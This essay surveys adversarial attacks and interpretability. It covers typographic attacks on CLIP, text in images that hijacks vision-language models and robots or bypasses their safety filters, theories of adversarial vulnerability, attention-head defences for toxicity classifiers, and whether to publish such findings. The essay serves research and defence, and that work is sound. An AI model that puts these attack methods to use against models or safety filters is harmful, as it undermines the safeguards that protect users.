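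Attackers can fool CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, by writing text on a picture. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron in CLIP that responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the text "$$$". This suggested that adding dollar signs to a picture of something else could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and CLIP did so when they were written across a picture of a dog. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack.

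Writing the wrong label on an image also works. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The attack works on real objects too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note that read "iPod".

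These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the attack works. A control using a meaningless word of the same size would also help, since eight copies of any word hide much of the meerkat. But hiding the meerkat is unlikely to explain a 95.5% probability for the exact label written on the image.

It is less clear how much the study of neurons contributed. According to the credits in the paper by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed typographic attacks after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images. Anyone who knows that CLIP does this can write "iPod" on an apple without studying the model's neurons. The dollar signs are better evidence that interpretability helps, because the neuron's behaviour suggested them and they don't spell out the label.

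If a neuron has two meanings, an attacker can use one to evoke the other. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues used the secondary meanings of CLIP neurons to generate entire images that mislead the model, instead of adding text to existing images.

### From attacks to explanations and back

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another to cause a misclassification, as with the baseball. In 2020, Mu and colleagues predicted such attacks from descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. A person had to read the descriptions or the atlas and think of an object to try, which limits how many attacks can be found this way.

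*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) starts with an attack in which an optimiser designs a synthetic patch that makes the network give a chosen wrong label to images of a chosen class. A person then looks at several such patches for anything that resembles a natural object. For instance, patches that made the network label bees as flies seemed to contain colourful balls, which led to the hypothesis that the network classifies bee features plus colourful balls as a fly. The researchers tested such hypotheses by pasting real photographs of the object into images.

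The second attack is a useful check because its photograph was not produced by optimisation. People easily see shapes in abstract patterns, so a synthetic patch that appears to show balls might work because of some fine texture instead. If a photograph of real balls has the same effect, the texture explanation becomes much less likely.

This method can also succeed where feature visualisation, which generates pictures of what a network responds to, offers little help. Indian and African elephants share so many features that the researchers found no evidence that these pictures could suggest anything useful to paste.

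Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE, finds natural images to paste by using embeddings, the vectors a network uses to encode images. On an ImageNet classifier, it reproduced copy/paste attacks from earlier work and found hundreds of other failures that are easy to describe.

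SNAFUE's results are encouraging for testers, but the method changes the role of interpretability. Carter and colleagues needed an explanation to think of the baseball, whereas SNAFUE can find a failure that a person explains afterwards. The number of failures it finds doesn't show how serious each one is, because a pasted object might change the label on most images of a class or on very few.

### What a failure in words adds

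A list of 32 pixels that turns one handwritten 4 into a 9 is of little use on another 4. The claim that a small baseball makes a particular network mistake grey whales for sharks covers every photograph of a grey whale, so anyone can test it on new ones. Adding the baseball caused the mistake often enough on 1,000 images to show that the failure recurs.

Like these attacks, an optimised adversarial patch can fool a network on many images, but people can understand the baseball and act on it. Carter and colleagues suspect that the noodles worked because the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. An engineer can count those pictures, add some of noodles in frying pans, and see whether the failure disappears. An optimised patch that looks like nothing in particular doesn't suggest a repair like this.

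People can also carry out an attack that they can describe. *Adversarial Doodles* (2023) explicitly aims for this with simple drawings that still fool a classifier when a person copies them by hand. It uses the drawings to find weaknesses that people can describe.

However, a successful attack confirms that the network fails without confirming the explanation that led to the attack. The baseball might work because of its stitching, as the atlas suggests, or because it is white and round. To find out which, a researcher could separately paste in a plain white ball and a strip of red stitching and compare the results. If the plain ball worked just as well, the baseball attack would still work, but an engineer who tried to repair the network's stitching detector would be working on the wrong problem.

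### Typographic attacks on current models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and follow instructions, are also vulnerable to text in images. Text written on an apple could only make CLIP mislabel it, but a model that follows instructions may obey the text. According to *Dyslexify* (2025), typographic attacks on vision-language models can reduce accuracy, bypass safety filters and hijack the model's goals.

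This matters more when the model controls a machine. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes several recent attacks. SceneTAP generates text that fits naturally into a scene and still works under real-world conditions. CHAI uses text in a robot's surroundings to influence what the robot does. The paper itself studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long, which slows the robot without necessarily causing a wrong answer.

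Models also read text differently from people. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one of two layers of text when both are legible. A person who checks an image may therefore see a different message from the one a model acts on.

These attacks rely on such models' ability to read text in images. Now that this ability is widely known, an attacker can try different wordings and placements, and has less need to examine neurons than the researchers who worked on CLIP in 2021 did.

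Interpretability may now be more useful for defence. *Dyslexify* locates the components of CLIP that make it sensitive to text and suppresses them while the model runs, without retraining it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also aims to defend models without retraining them.

A defender can check such a repair by running known typographic attacks on the altered model. If the researchers picked the wrong components, many of those attacks will still work. But if they found only some of the right ones, the known attacks might fail while unusual lettering or a different script still fools the model. To claim that the model now ignores text in general, the defender has to assume that the explanation includes all the relevant components.

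## What accounts of adversarial vulnerability predict

It is easy to see why a network might mistake a baseball's red stitching for a shark's mouth. Most adversarial examples are harder to explain, because the changes to the pixels are faint and look like noise. If researchers knew why these changes work, they might be able to predict which ones will fool a network, or whether an attack on one network will also fool another. In one account, the cause is in the training data, and in another, it is in how networks store what they have learned.

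### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.

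Suppose a picture's overall shape gives +1 for cats and −1 for dogs and is right 90% of the time, while a faint texture gives +0.1 or −0.1 and is right 99% of the time. A network trained only for accuracy will rely more on the texture. An attacker who can change either number by 0.2 can turn the texture's 0.1 into −0.1 but can only lower the shape's 1 to 0.8, so the texture is useful for classification but not robust to attack.

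To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of images that look mislabelled to a person, such as a dog labelled "cat". They picked a new label for each image, altered the image slightly so that a standard network gave it that label, and stored it under the new label. They then trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

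On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the fresh network was right 63.3% of the time when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a stricter version, every image of a given class got the same new label, so a network that learned from what people can see would be consistently wrong. The fresh network still scored 43.7%, so the alterations must carry information about the labels they target.

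If fragile patterns cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only what an already robust network used, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. That robustness is much weaker against larger changes to the input. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 2.0% accuracy under attack at a radius of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. They found that the rebuilt images still contain fragile patterns.

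The account also predicts which networks will share a weakness. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and the architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by attacks designed for a ResNet-50. But five is a small sample, and running the attacks directly on another network is easier than predicting their success this way.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on fragile patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) is more hopeful for interpretability, hypothesising that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as natural features. If they were, a network should be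 able to learn good representations from them alone.

### Features that share too few dimensions

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that activating one feature also changes the readings of others.

Take five features in a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend in its direction. Each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.309 and with the other two by cos 144° = −0.809, so if x₁ to x₅ are the true strengths,

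reading of feature 1 = x₁ + 0.309(x₂ + x₅) − 0.809(x₃ + x₄).

Pushing both neighbours up by e raises this reading by about 0.62e, although x₁ hasn't changed. The network can filter out small interference by ignoring readings below a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removes the interference from one neighbour at full strength (0.309) but not from two (0.618). That may be enough for ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can choose combinations that ordinary inputs almost never contain.

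Suppose the network answers with the index of the highest reading, and the right answer is the index of the largest x. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), the first two readings are 0.755 and 0.685, and the network correctly answers 1. Raising x₃ from 0 to 0.1 changes them to 0.674 and 0.716, so the network answers 2, although x₁ is still the largest. If the five directions were at right angles, the change would have affected only the third reading.

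*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that adversarial vulnerability in small networks that reconstruct artificial features more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack from the overlaps. To favour label k over label j, the change to input i should be proportional to

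vᵢ · (w_k − w_j),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, and w_k and w_j are the directions in which it reads the two labels. For an attack from label 1 to label 2 in the plane, the five values are −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The attack changes x₃ and x₅ more than it changes the evidence for either label, which may be why adversarial changes look so arbitrary.

### Do attacks follow the interference?

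Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks, with three times as many labels as dimensions, to pick the label with the most evidence. The changes that PGD found pointed almost exactly where the formula predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of one score minus the other, and PGD follows gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients is a better test, and its changes had a similarity of 0.55 on the largest network. When the network had as many dimensions as labels, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

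On this account, whether an attack transfers between networks should depend on how each arranges its feature directions. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks. A different arrangement can reverse an attack's effect. If a second network placed the five features around the circle in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, raising x₃ would help label 1 against label 2.

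The data influence how a network arranges its features, because training tends to prevent interference between features that often occur together. When the features occurred independently, networks trained from different random seeds arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When each feature tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only in these toy networks.

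Experiments on image classifiers added a narrow layer just before the final scores and tested whether an attack that changes the prediction from "truck" to "car" also moves the scores for other classes, such as "horse" and "ship", as the overlaps predict. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer showed the same trend. Some of the high correlation is unavoidable, because with two dimensions, two numbers determine how an attack moves all ten scores.

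The correlation can be high even without a narrow layer. In vision transformers that lacked one, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Widening the narrow layer, however, did not make the classifiers robust. Going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between labels from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Interference in the final layer seems to predict the form of an attack much better than whether one exists. Features may still interfere in earlier layers, and Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

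### Can the evidence separate the accounts?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) explore whether superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They showed that training toy networks on adversarial examples reduces superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a proxy. At a given number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition.

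The other account predicts this result too. A network that has learned to ignore fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so robustness could reduce superposition even if superposition didn't cause the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis most needed to test whether superposition causes vulnerability, but they couldn't, because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

PGD also raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many interfering features. But the single-step attack left the number almost unchanged at 128, and SAE features can be unstable under small changes anyway.

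The mislabelled training set doesn't settle the matter either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network could learn the right labels from them. This seems possible, provided the new network arranges its features similarly.

Crawford and colleagues try to sort individual attacks by whether they also affect other copies of the network. They train four more copies from different random seeds and measure how much an attack changes the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the output changes as much as it would between two real images with the original and adversarial labels. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, many weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly affected the copies as well.

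Bugs also seem fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the images, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but examples designed not to transfer reverted to the original label 85.7% of the time.

They read a high score as a sign that the attack changes fragile, predictive patterns in the data. But copies that share an arrangement of features would also share interference between those features, and therefore attacks, so the score can't distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that neither explains every attack.

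Both causes probably exist. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, every input is reliable evidence for its label, so the attacks come from how the network stores that evidence. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, a new network learned patterns from the alterations that also hold in real photographs. How much each cause contributes in an ordinary classifier is still unknown.

An attacker who has the weights needs neither account, because projected gradient descent finds adversarial changes to the input without them. Predictions would be more valuable for attacking a network whose weights the attacker can't see. There, a theory would have to work better than the simple method of attacking a similar network and trying the resulting inputs on the target.

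### Switching off the heads that carry an attack

A defender can look for the components an attack works through even without knowing why adversarial examples exist. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) did this for toxic text classifiers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on Jigsaw, a set of human-written comments, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. Each model has 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.

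Their attack replaces words with close substitutes. In one case, changing "USA" to "us" in a complaint about the immigration system made a classifier label it toxic. They collected the successful attacks, set each head's output to zero in turn, and ranked the heads by how much this helped. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, then on attacked text, with the two top-ranked heads switched off and with two kinds of retraining.

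| Classifier | No defence | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Attacked text added to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

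Accuracy without a defence is close to zero because the attacked text includes only successful attacks. Between 33% and 69% of attempts succeeded, depending on the classifier.

Switching off two heads needs no retraining and lowers accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw comments by less than one percentage point, but a filter that called every comment non-toxic would be more accurate on attacked text. Only 7.9% of Jigsaw comments are toxic, so this filter would score 92.1% on unaltered text. The comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked included 583 toxic ones, and 5,026 attacks succeeded against BERT and 2,415 against RoBERTa. At least 88% of the successful attacks on BERT and 76% of those on RoBERTa must therefore have started from non-toxic comments, which the filter would label correctly. Both figures are higher than the accuracy with two heads off.

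Furniturewala and Zubiaga's other tests suggest that this is much of what happened. On a balanced set of comments, switching off the top head alone lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%. On a set with 90% toxic comments, switching off two heads lowered accuracy by about 37 points. They conclude that these heads detect toxic content. Without the heads, the classifier resists attacks that make harmless comments look toxic, but it misses more toxic comments.

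The heads are a stable finding, since those chosen on half of the attacks worked equally well on the other half, to within one point. On ToxiGen, though, switching them off helped less than either kind of retraining.

Switching off one of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, recovered 37.3 points of accuracy on attacked text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's abstract seems to imply that this model, too, loses little accuracy on unaltered text, but they acknowledge that they haven't measured the loss.

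All the accuracies in the table are for attacks designed against the original classifiers. An attacker who learned of the defence could search again with the heads switched off and might find an attack that works through other heads.

### What to publish

Researchers have reported that knowing the internal mechanisms behind refusals can reduce the resources needed to attack safety-trained language models. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. This raises the question of how much detail researchers should publish.

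The main argument for openness is that developers can't repair a weakness they haven't heard of, and outsiders can't check a claim without the details. Secrecy may also delay attacks only briefly if capable attackers can find the same mechanism themselves. The argument for restraint is that most potential attackers aren't that capable, and a published explanation, especially one with working code, can save them the difficult part of the work.

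The standard compromise in software security is to tell the developer about a flaw first and publish it after the repair. This could work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it works badly for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't change the copies people already have.

It seems sensible to judge each finding by what it adds to the methods attackers already have. Naming the vulnerable heads in a toxicity classifier adds little, since a gradient attack succeeds without that knowledge and anyone with the weights can repeat the search. A finding that makes it much easier to attack refusals deserves more caution. Researchers could publish the mechanism and the size of the effect but give the working tools only to developers and trusted testers, though this would make the result harder for other scientists to reproduce.

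If networks trained on similar data share weaknesses, details about an open model could help people attack a closed one, which complicates this judgement. The toy experiments, in which attacks transferred between networks at rates from 5% to 98%, don't reliably estimate this risk for real models.
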